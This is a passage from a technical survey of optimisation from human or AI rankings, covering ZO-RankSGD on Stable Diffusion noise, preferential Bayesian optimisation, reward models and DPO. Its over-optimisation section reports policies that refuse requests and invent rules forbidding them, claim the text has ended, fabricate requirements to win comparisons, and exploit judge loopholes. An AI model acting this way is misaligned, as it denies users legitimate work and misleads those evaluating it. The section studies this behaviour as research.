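| Weights | Worth of 100 ranked candidates |
|---|---|
| In proportion to rank, best to worst (ZO-RankSGD) | 95 |
| Equal, best quarter against worst quarter (Ye) | 81 |
| Logarithmic for the best half, minus the average weight (natural evolution strategies) | 64 |
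| Logarithmic, best half only (CMA-ES) | 48 |
| Equal, best quarter only | 40 |

This agrees with Ye's factor of two. It doesn't show that CMA-ES should change how it moves the mean, because CMA-ES often works with a large h, where f is far from linear. Near a minimum, a candidate may rank last because it lies far away, and the opposite step may be just as bad. Hansen notes that longer steps tend to rank worse, and rescales the poor candidates' steps before using them to update C.

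### The work of sorting

These bounds count candidates, which is the right measure when each candidate requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation. For a human judge, the number of decisions matters too. Sorting 20 candidates by comparing pairs takes at least 62 decisions in the worst case, since there are 20! possible orders. The resulting ranking gives a search direction about as accurate as one from 27 separate comparisons of random pairs. The judge would therefore help the search more by comparing 62 separate pairs, although the program would have to produce 124 candidates instead of 20.

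Ye's equal weights reduce the judge's work because the order within each quarter doesn't matter. The judge only has to pick out the best five and the worst five candidates. This takes at least 26 pairwise decisions in the worst case and is as useful as about 23 separate comparisons. At that rate, the 350 rounds in the example would still require about 9,100 decisions, or 25 hours at ten seconds each. Ranking saves a person time only if looking at many candidates together is faster than judging them in pairs.

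## People ranking images

Most of the judges so far were programs that sorted candidates by a known score. Tang and colleagues also tried ZO-RankSGD with themselves as the judges. They ranked pictures from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text prompts.

### Searching the starting noise

Users of Stable Diffusion often run one prompt with many random seeds and keep the best picture. The seed determines the starting noise, so Tang and colleagues search the noise directly and leave the model and the prompt unchanged.

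This requires similar starting noise to give similar pictures. Some samplers, the procedures that turn noise into a picture, add fresh randomness along the way, so the same starting noise can give different pictures. Tang and colleagues use only samplers that add none, such as DDIM and DPM-Solver, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. In their example of a skiing teddy bear, adding normally distributed noise of variance 0.1 to the starting noise produces similar pictures.

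The user alternates between two kinds of screen.

1. The program shows six pictures made from noise near the current point. The user ranks the best k of them and may choose any k. From this ranking the program estimates the uphill direction.
2. The program shows the choices of the usual line search (the current picture and a series of steps, each half as long as the one before), plus the best of the pictures just ranked. The search continues from the user's favourite.

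Standard ZO-RankSGD uses the ranked candidates only to estimate a direction, so it can lose a good picture that the user has already seen. The modified program prevents this by carrying the best candidate over to the second screen. If the current picture wins on that screen, the program collects another ranking around the same point and averages the new estimate with the earlier ones. It discards these estimates once the search moves.

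Tang and colleagues set the search radius h to 0.1, which they considered small but still large enough for people to see differences. They stopped after 10 to 20 rounds, a number they chose from experience.

The steps on the second screen can be much longer than h. After a full ranking of six, the longest step changes each number in the array by about 0.56 on average, more than five times as much as the perturbations the user ranked. It also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 1.15, although the model is designed for 1. The published algorithm never rescales the noise, so the user has to reject any step that spoils the picture.

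### 576 numbers or 16,384

Tang and colleagues describe the noise as a 64 × 3 × 3 array, which gives the 576 dimensions mentioned in earlier sections. This doesn't match Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed image that is eight times smaller on each side and has four values at each position. A standard 512 × 512 pixel picture therefore starts from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. So 576 is probably a mistake, and the search probably had about 28 times as many dimensions.

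For a nearly linear objective, a full ranking of six images gives a direction about 85° from the gradient in 576 dimensions and about 89° in 16,384. Twenty rounds also supply little information. Ranking six images yields at most 9.5 bits and picking one of six at most 2.6, so 20 rounds with both screens yield fewer than 250 bits, which is less than half a bit per coordinate even in 576 dimensions.

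The search can still find a better picture, because many noise arrays may give a good one. But it can't have come close to identifying the best array. It is also unclear how much of any improvement came from the estimated directions and how much from repeatedly keeping the best of the pictures shown.

### Examples chosen and judged by their makers

Tang and colleagues present selected before-and-after pictures. In one, the fingers and eyes look more accurate after the search. In another, the orange juice mentioned in the prompt appears. A third shows a more appealing muscular figure.

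These examples show that a person can steer the generator this way, but not how often or how well it works. The people who ranked the pictures also selected and described the results. No outside raters compared the pictures without knowing which was which, and there is no reported success rate.

Tang and colleagues also omit an important control, which is to have users pick the best picture from a similar number of new seeds. The starting pictures were already the best of several seeds, but the search then showed the user somewhere between 60 and 240 more pictures, depending on whether a "round" means one screen or two. Someone who looked at that many new seeds would probably find a better picture too. If quality is normally distributed across seeds, the best of 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

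Tang and colleagues compare the human-guided search with one that has no human judge. They ran the same algorithm with the same settings for 50 rounds on rankings by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Some of the resulting pictures looked worse to them than the starting pictures, which they attribute to the noisy internet data used to train CLIP. The examples show that a higher CLIP score doesn't guarantee a picture that people prefer. They are weaker evidence that human feedback works better, because the results of both searches were judged by the same taste that guided the human one.

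### Interactive evolution and tired users

People steered searches by choosing pictures long before diffusion models existed. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program produces variants of a design and a person's choices replace the fitness function, the formula that normally determines which variants survive. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) recommends this method when writing a fitness function is as hard as solving the problem. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user's fatigue in IEC* (2008) cites earlier uses in computer graphics lighting, fashion design, coffee blending and cochlear implant fitting.

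As the title of the 2008 paper suggests, a persistent difficulty was that users got tired. Researchers tried several remedies:

- showing the user only some of the variants;
- dividing the judging among many users online;
- letting a fitted model of the user's taste make the choices for a few generations;
- asking for simpler judgements, as in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009), which replaces the comparison of all variants with comparisons of two.

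The fitted model saves the most work, but *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* points out that it gives the user less immediate control. The model may also follow the latest choices too closely or too loosely.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024) measured how judges change during a session. Participants evaluated software designs and then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 8 (completely agree). They leaned towards disagreeing that the session took too long (3.44) and towards agreeing that they paid more attention at the beginning (5.13). They also spent the most time per evaluation in the first interaction. The study attributes the later speed partly to lower interest and partly to practice. These have opposite effects on accuracy, so a program can't tell from time alone whether a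 judge has become careless.

For a ranking-based search, a loss of attention comes at a bad time, because the closest comparisons tend to come last.

### Tests with a known target

Only the person using an image model knows what picture they wanted, so it is hard for anyone else to measure whether they got it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, solve this by giving people a picture to aim for. They generate a picture with a model, show it to a person, and ask the person to reproduce it with the same model. The model has already made the picture once, so a failure means the person couldn't steer the model to it. Other people then rate how close the attempt came.

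In the main test, 277 people tried to reproduce pictures from ten image models, and a smaller study of language models followed the same plan. Participants had five attempts at a text prompt, and raters found 60% of the image reproductions unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in only 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This small gain came largely from having several tries. A program that rewrote the first prompt equally often, without access to the goal, achieved more than half of the improvement. The experiment with Stable Diffusion lacks this kind of control.

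Vafa and colleagues then let people choose among suggested pictures after the first prompt. This improved the results more than twice as much as rewriting the prompt did. The program had been trained to suggest pictures by reinforcement learning with simulated users, so the result supports using choices as feedback but doesn't test a search that starts without training.

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, also used known targets. Users started from a picture that resembled the target but that further prompting could hardly bring closer. In each round they saw several pictures and selected any number of them, typically with a limit of 50 questions. Thirty outside volunteers compared the final pictures with those of five other methods, and the new method did best. It fits a statistical model to the user's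 choices, as the next section explains, and adjusts a small set of parameters that warp the generator's internal features instead of searching through thousands of noise values.

Another option is to ask about the picture's content. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) selects questions about interpretable visual features by how much information the answers should provide.

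### How far apart to place the candidates

A small search radius h makes a human judge less reliable, while a large one lets curvature distort the ranking. A simple case shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the judge perceives each candidate's quality with a normal error of standard deviation s, and f curves with strength L in every direction. For comparisons of random pairs in many dimensions, the number needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to

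1 + s²/(h²‖g‖²) + h²L²d/(2‖g‖²),

where g is the gradient. The 1 stands for an error-free judge and a perfectly straight slope. The second term comes from the judge's errors and shrinks as h grows. The third comes from curvature and grows with h.

If the second and third terms both equal 1 at h = 0.1, other choices of h have these effects:

| Search radius h | Comparisons needed, relative to the ideal case |
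|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 times |
| 0.03 | 12 times |
| 0.1 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times |
| 1 | 101 times |

Being wrong by a factor of three in either direction roughly triples or quadruples the work, and an error of a factor of ten makes the search impractical for a person.

The formula also shows why progress gets harder. When the slope halves, both terms quadruple, and the best possible factor rises from 3 to 9. The best h stays the same, so changing it doesn't help. If the judge gets tired and s doubles, the program should spread the candidates out a little, raising h from 0.1 to 0.14. The best possible factor then rises from 3 to 5.

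Real pictures are less regular than this. If f curves more sharply in some directions than in others, a large h can also tilt the estimated direction, and more rankings won't correct it. Tang and colleagues' rule is to make h as small as people can still perceive, which protects against this error. But people rank barely visible differences unreliably, so it is safer to keep h somewhat above that limit.

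### How much of the order to ask for

Tang and colleagues let users decide how many of the six images to rank. The next table shows how much each additional ranked image helps ZO-RankSGD if the judge makes no errors and f is nearly linear within the search radius.

| What the user returns | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| The best of six | 3.0 |
| The best two, in order | 4.6 |
| The best three, in order | 5.5 |
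| All six, in order | 6.4 |

Ranking only the top three of six pictures provides 86% of the value of a full ranking. Sorting the other three, which the user likes least and may find tedious to compare, adds less value than one more comparison would.

The loss is far greater if the aim is to learn the whole order. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies a judge who sees the same k items repeatedly. In one version the judge ranks all of them each time, and in the other names only the winner. The perceived quality of each item includes a fresh random error with variance at most V. The learner must put every pair in the right order unless their true scores differ by less than ε.

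Up to logarithmic factors, the number of times the judge has to answer is of order

- V/ε² with full rankings;
- V/(P_min·ε²) with winners only, where P_min is the probability that the least successful item wins.

Alovisetti and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for the worst case, so no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/P_min. This is because winner-only answers give no information about the order of two poor items until one of them wins. With six items, P_min is at most 1/6, so the factor is at least 6, but it can be much larger. If the five candidates from the first section have scores 5, 1, 9, 3 and 4, and errors make pairwise choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, candidate C, which has the worst score, wins only about once in 3,600 rounds.

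An optimiser needs a direction for its next step, not an exact measure of how bad C is. For finding that direction, the winner alone is almost half as useful as the full order of six items. Alovisetti and colleagues' result therefore matters most to someone who wants to collect a reusable ranking of a fixed set. Their theory also assumes that the judge's errors are equally large in both formats, but a person who has to sort all the items may take less care over the last few.

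### Sliders, pairs and lists

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026, written in 2022) tested six formats for measuring people's opinions in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They analysed data from 360 participants, 30 for each combination of format and task. One task was to shorten news articles while preserving the meaning, using four settings of a language model. The other was to improve the colours of photographs, using five settings. A Bayesian optimiser proposed new versions after the first four rounds, and participants could stop when satisfied or continue up to round 20.

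The formats were

- a slider for one result;
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed;
- a slider for each of several results;
- a ranking without ties;
- a ranking with ties;
- a ranking with ties and gaps, in which users place results on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent".

People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who compared two or used several sliders. Ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but in the summarising task it didn't take longer per item. Participants chose "I don't know" more often when a ranking didn't allow ties, which suggests that people forced to give a strict order would guess some of it.

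Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with gaps, or pairs if quick decisions matter most. The evidence for ranking with gaps is stronger in the colour task, where it had the highest estimated satisfaction with the proposals during the search. In the summarising task, the statistical model showed no significant difference between ranking with gaps and the two other ranking formats.

The final questionnaire doesn't establish whether people prefer rankings or pairs. For summaries, the paper reports average satisfaction of 73.7 out of 100 for rankings with ties and 63.8 for pairs. Its statistical model gives nearly the opposite, about 59 for rankings and 69 for pairs. Several other results in the text also disagree with the tables, so the study is more useful for judging which formats are workable than for measuring the exact differences between them.

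The gaps also help compare rounds. Separate rankings don't show whether the best result of one round is better than the best of the next. A fixed scale links the rounds, though it brings back some of the difficulties of scoring. Ou and colleagues point out that an option shared between rounds can also link them. The second screen in the Stable Diffusion experiment provides one because it always includes the current picture.

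ZO-RankSGD could also accept ties without any change to its estimator. The program would leave out the arrow between two tied pictures, as it already does for pictures the user hasn't ranked.

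## Fitting a model of the preferences first

ZO-RankSGD discards each ranking after using it to estimate a direction, so it has to start again for each new prompt or user. Developers who use a reward model instead store people's answers and fit the model to them. The model then replaces the judge while they train the policy.

### From stored pairs to scores

The usual procedure, as described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), starts from a language model that has already learned from good example answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Here q is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ is the other.

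The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs the score r(q, y), which plays the role of −f. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded choice has a probability of σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)). Training looks for the r that makes all the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

−average of ln σ(r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻)).

If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, the reward model gives the choice a probability of 73%, and the pair's loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The gradient with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability of the opposite choice, so it is 2.7 times as large for the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all scores for one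 prompt doesn't change it.

### Training the policy against the scores

The policy π(y|q) is the probability that the language model answers q with y. Developers train it to maximise

average of r(q, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy drifts away. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers that people judged, and it discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Developers usually maximise this quantity by reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

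The best possible policy has a simple formula:

π*(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) · exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and the good answer scores one point higher. The best policy then gives the good answer 23% of the time with β = 1, 86% with β = 0.25 and 99.96% with β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy rely heavily on a one-point difference, which is only as trustworthy as the reward model.

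### Rankings can train a reward model too

For rankings of more than two answers, Rafailov and colleagues point to the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward.

Take the five candidates from the first section, with scores f of 5, 1, 9, 3 and 4, and set r = −f. The order B, D, E, A, C has the probability

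0.83 × 0.66 × 0.73 × 0.98 = 0.39.

Training the reward model on rankings means maximising such products. If the judge returns only the best two, the product has only two factors, so a reward model can be trained on the answers of any (m,k)-ranking oracle.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) build an ordering from ratings. People watch a robot's runs one at a time and rate each one, for example as bad, neutral or good. In each training step, the program draws one run with each rating and ranks these runs by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3. Ordinary ranks jump when two runs swap places, so the program uses smoothed ranks, which have a gradient.

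Kharyal and colleagues tested the method on a fixed set of rated runs and with new ratings collected during training. So a reward model can learn from rankings and from a live judge. Unlike direct search, which keeps an improved x, fitting a reward model keeps a function that can score outputs nobody has judged.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

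r(q, y) = β ln(π*(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) + β ln Z(q).

Computing Z(q) would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z(q) cancels in that difference. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

−average of ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺|q)/π_ref(y⁺|q)) − β ln(π(y⁻|q)/π_ref(y⁻|q))).

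At the start π equals π_ref, so the predicted probability is 50% for every pair. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the other raises the prediction only to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to change by a factor of about 22,000. This is less drastic than it sounds, because the probability of a 200-word answer is a product of 200 factors, and a change of 5% in each is enough. (The loss depends only on this ratio, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.)

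DPO is "direct" in a different sense from ZO-RankSGD, because it fits the Bradley–Terry model to stored pairs, as reward-model training does. The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward that can score any answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit and separate reward models that can share the same data, loss and underlying language model. The implicit models tended to do worse on unfamiliar data because they relied more on superficial cues in the wording.

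### If the link function is wrong

Both DPO and the usual reward model assume a logistic link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link can distort the inferred rewards and the resulting policy, and develops methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular link.

Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model but click the wrong button 10% of the time. When the true gap between two answers is 1, they click the better one 68% of the time, and a logistic fit gives a gap of 0.78. When the true gap is 3, the fit gives 1.83, and the fitted gap never exceeds 2.2. The fit still orders the answers correctly, but it shrinks large gaps more than small ones. This matters when training weighs a big improvement on one prompt against small losses on others, or against the drift penalty.

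ZO-RankSGD avoids this problem because it uses no link function, but some direct methods for noisy judges, such as that of Lu and colleagues, need one.

### When a separate reward model helps

A separate reward model can't add information to the preferences it learns from, and it may lose some. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why training with one still gives the strongest results. Its best-supported explanation is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. When it is, a fairly simple reward model can learn to judge answers from the available pairs, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best for some simple reward model.

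Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, the result depends on whether the reward model is flexible enough to express people's true reward and whether the policy is flexible enough to express the best behaviour.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best behaviour | Equally good | DPO at least as good |
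| Policy can't | Separate reward model at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy is too limited, DPO fits it to the recorded preferences as closely as it can, but the result may not give the highest reward. Collecting new pairs during training doesn't always fix this. If the reward model is too limited, its errors carry over to the policy. DPO avoids this source of error because it doesn't fit a separate reward model.

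The amount of data also matters. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika and colleagues (2024) derive error bounds for linear rewards and a matching class of policies. According to Shi and colleagues, the bound after n pairs is of order √(d_R/n) with a separate reward model and d_P/n with DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy. If d_R = 100 and d_P = 10,000, DPO's bound is smaller only above a million pairs. This comparison is rough because it ignores constant factors, but it shows why a small reward model has an advantage when data are scarce.

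Shi and colleagues find that learning a reward first has an advantage over DPO even when the reward model and the policy are the same size. Suppose the true reward depends on only s of d features. With n comparisons, reward learning can reach an error of order s·log(d)/n, much as SCOBO benefits from a sparse gradient, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. DPO can't use the sparsity because a policy generates one word at a time. The right probability for the next word depends on the value of everything that could follow it, and that value depends on both the reward and the starting model's word probabilities.

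The proof covers only two-word answers, and the practical version of the sparse estimator has an error of order √(s·log(d)/n), which falls more slowly. But experiments with a 774-million-parameter language model support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and separate reward learning did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

### A model of one person's taste

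Preferential Bayesian optimisation lies between direct search and the usual reward model. It fits a model of the hidden objective, but usually for a single task, and it uses the model's uncertainty to choose each question. The exoskeleton study and the image search of Rajagopalan and colleagues both work this way. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes the standard loop:

1. Start with a prior, a description of which functions f are plausible before anyone answers a question. This is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the values of f at any set of points as jointly normal, with similar values at nearby points.
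2. Ask the person to compare two candidates.
3. Update the model by Bayes' rule, typically with Thurstone's link. The exact result isn't a normal distribution, so the program approximates it with one centred on the most probable values.
4. Choose the next pair with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful each possible question would be.

The acquisition rule in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) selects the pair x, x′ for which the model's estimate of the difference f(x) − f(x′) is most uncertain. After each round of duels, the method drops every candidate x that has a rival x′ against which even an optimistic estimate of x's chance of winning is below 1/2. In a session of 10,000 duels, the first three rounds have 100, 1,000 and 3,163 duels.

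Within a round, the program chooses its questions without using that round's answers. This keeps the answers statistically independent of the choice of questions, which allows narrower error bars. At the end of the round, the program uses the answers to decide which candidates to drop.

The regret of this method after T duels is of order √(Γ·T), up to logarithms. Γ measures how much T answers could reveal about f. It grows very slowly with T if the prior allows only very smooth functions, and faster if it allows rougher ones. Two methods from 2024 had weaker bounds. Xu and colleagues' bound was (Γ·T)^(3/4), and Pásztor and colleagues' was Γκ²√T, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link. If scores range from −5 to 5, κ is more than 22,000, because the logistic curve is almost flat when one candidate is far better. The new method avoids this factor because later rounds compare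 only good candidates, whose scores are similar, so the slope is close to 1/4.

For very smooth functions, halving the error takes about four times as many duels, ignoring logarithms. For rougher functions it takes 2^(2+d/ν) times as many, where ν describes the smoothness. With ν = 2.5 that is a factor of 21 for six parameters and 1,024 for 20 parameters. Noisy function values have a lower bound of the same order, so, as with the 2012 bounds, asking for comparisons instead of values isn't the main difficulty. (Kayal and colleagues call this match informal because the lower bound assumes normal errors, which don't produce the Bradley–Terry model.)

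### More parameters

In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling the whole space. One of their methods, TuRPBO, searches for candidates only inside a trust region around the best point so far. The region expands after several candidates in a row beat that point and shrinks after several in a row lose to it.

Another method, PrefSQP, is close to direct search. It compares the current point with d random neighbours, fits a Gaussian process to the answers, and estimates the gradient and curvature of f from the fitted model. It uses these estimates to compute a step, then adjusts the step's length with a further comparison. Unlike SCOBO, it estimates the curvature and can reuse earlier answers, but it must assume a prior and a link.

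The tests used simulated robots with 33 and 102 policy weights. Each run began with 5d random evaluations and continued for 10d iterations, where d is the number of weights, so the larger robot needed 1,020 iterations. TuRPBO found the best policies on both robots. The local methods were less reliable without a good starting region, and global search could do better on very smooth functions. The judge was always a simulation with random noise, so the tests don't show how the methods cope with people who are inconsistent or can't see a difference.

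Fitting the model also makes the user wait. On a test function with 64 parameters, TuRPBO needed about five seconds of computing per iteration. A third method by Menn and colleagues, which chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the gradient, needed 49 seconds with only 32 parameters. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moves this work to before the session by training a neural network on many optimisation tasks to propose the next pair directly. During a session, this is several orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods.

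### How the routes compare

| | Direct search | Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of answers | Mostly one step | The whole session | Any number of training runs | Any number of training runs |
| New prompts | Only if x is the weights of a policy | Usually a new session | Yes | Yes |
| Live judge | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
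| Link function | Often none | Thurstone or logistic | Usually logistic | Usually logistic |
| Typical failure | Too many questions, or a poor local minimum | Poor fit or slow computing with many parameters | Policy exploits errors in the reward model | Implicit reward misjudges unfamiliar answers |

The row on new prompts depends on what x is. If x is the starting noise for an image, finding noise that gives a good picture of a teddy bear doesn't help find noise that gives a good picture of a bridge. But if x is the weights of a policy, any change the search makes will affect the policy's behaviour on every prompt, including ones that no judge has seen.

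### Forty answers or 164,000

Each round of the Stable Diffusion search has two screens, one for ranking and one for choosing a favourite. Twenty rounds take under 15 minutes if a ranking takes 30 seconds and a choice takes ten. With the ten iterations per parameter used by Menn and colleagues, preferential Bayesian optimisation of 576 numbers would take 5,760 duels, or 16 hours at ten seconds each. Fitting a model is more attractive when there are few parameters. The exoskeleton study, for example, used 20 duels for six parameters.

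A model that serves many prompts needs a different number of labels. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges for general chat on about 164,000 examples labelled by another AI. A person would need about 456 hours to label that many at ten seconds each.

| Task | Judgements |
|---|---|
| One picture by direct search | 40 |
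| 4,100 pictures, each with its own search | 164,000 |
| Labels for a judge that covers many prompts | 164,000 |
| Answers to judge in one long training run | 1.2 million or more |

If every prompt had its own session, 4,100 prompts would therefore take as many human judgements as labelling the data for a general judge. The last row shows how much work people would have to do if they judged every answer during training. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024. That is 1.2 million answers if the batch size counts answers, and 9.8 million if it counts prompts, each with eight answers. At ten seconds each, even the smaller number would take people 3,400 hours, and a second training run would take as long again, whereas a fitted judge can be reused without more human judgements.

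### Over-optimisation

A reward model also repeats its errors, and it is most reliable for answers like those in its training data. Training a policy against the reward model makes the policy produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

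Rare errors in a reward model matter more as a program searches through more answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model gives the top score. These errors would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test. But a program that generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one would return nonsense about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers it would do so 63% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

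Liu and colleagues measured the effect using a large AI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained policies against those judges, and had the large model grade the results. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the top score of 9 from the judge they trained with, but the large model's grades fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a penalty for drift prevented it.

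Agreement with the large model on a fixed test set poorly predicted how well a judge would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly agreed with the large model slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet after training, the large model gave poor grades to policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge and high grades to those trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge.

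### Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation for DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. One would expect this if DPO fits an implicit reward, which can be wrong in the same way as an explicit one.

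Direct search with a live judge removes the mismatch between the judge and a model of the judge, but not the mismatch between what the judge prefers and what is actually good. The second mismatch can be large. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, the large model's preferences defined quality, and it gave high grades to one policy that had learned to refuse requests, invent rules that forbade them, and praise its own refusals. Asked for an essay on good habits, this policy replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. A direct method that queried the large model itself would be rewarded for the same trick.

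Asking only for comparisons doesn't help either. In a further test, the judge saw two answers at a time, and each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. With a judge that reasoned before deciding, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to claim that the text had ended, to make up extra requirements that only its own answer met, and to praise itself. A different AI judge, GPT-4.1, often mistook the made-up requirements for the user's. On a public benchmark with that judge, the policy scored 90.8% for creative writing, higher than many much stronger models.

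Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes a policy exploits first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems, and some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. It exploited the pattern with the highest product first in all 12, and the pattern that the judge accepted most often first in only six.

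A trick therefore has to occur before training can reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training because the original policy almost never produced them. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the 12 runs, each pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its use clearly rose sharply. These numbers depend on the training method, but they suggest that a 40-answer session with one person gives a search little chance to discover a rare trick, though a search that starts near a common weakness, such as a taste for bright colours, does not need to.

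Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, rewards each answer relative to seven others to the same prompt, so a trick that gets accepted earns a large reward when the other seven fail. Rankings have a similar effect. ZO-RankSGD gives the best of five candidates the same weight whether it is excellent or just the least bad, so a candidate that fools the judge has full influence even when all five are poor.

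A person who notices a trick can start ranking it last, which a fixed reward model can't do. But if one trick is blocked, the policy may just find another. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, the policy then exploited a different one in all four runs.

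## Improving robot policies from trajectory preferences

The theorem for ZO-RankSGD assumes a judge who can rank policies by their average return. A person can only watch single runs, called trajectories. The same policy can produce both good and bad runs, because the starting position, the surroundings and the policy's own actions may vary at random. A judge comparing two runs can therefore favour the worse policy, either by misjudging the runs or because the better policy was unlucky.

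If x is the policy's weights, −f(x) is the policy's average return over all the runs it might produce. Two methods by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying search for a better x using comparisons of runs, but they handle chance variation between runs differently.

### When the better policy loses most comparisons

Asking more people about the same two runs reduces the judges' errors but not the effect of luck. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), give an example in which even a perfect judge usually prefers the worse policy's run. To put numbers on it, suppose a steady policy earns 1 in every run, while a risky policy earns 5 in 15% of its runs, 2 in 25%, and nothing in the rest. The risky policy is better on average (1.25 against 1), but its run beats the steady policy's only 40% of the time. Taking the majority over more pairs makes the wrong choice more likely, and with 101 pairs the majority favours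 the steady policy about 98% of the time.

How often the risky policy wins depends on the judge's link function:

| Judge | Chance of preferring the risky policy's run |
|---|---|
| Always right about the two runs | 40% |
| Bradley–Terry | 49% |
| Linear link, 1/2 + 0.1 × difference in return | 52.5% |

Only the least discerning judge, the one with a linear link, favours the better policy. With a linear link, the average probability of winning depends only on the average difference in return, so against a run that earns 1, a rare run that earns 5 counts four times as much as a run that earns 2. A judge who is always right counts each as one win.

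Showing several runs at once also helps. If a perfect judge compares the average of ten runs from each policy, the risky policy wins about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be poor at averaging ten runs in their heads.

(Someone who wants a dependable robot might prefer the steady policy and be right to. The example shows an error only if the goal is the average return, as it is for both methods.)

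### ZPG: turning votes into return differences

The earlier method, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), averages estimated differences in return instead of votes. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1 and create a second policy with weights x + hu.
2. Run both policies N times and pair up the runs.
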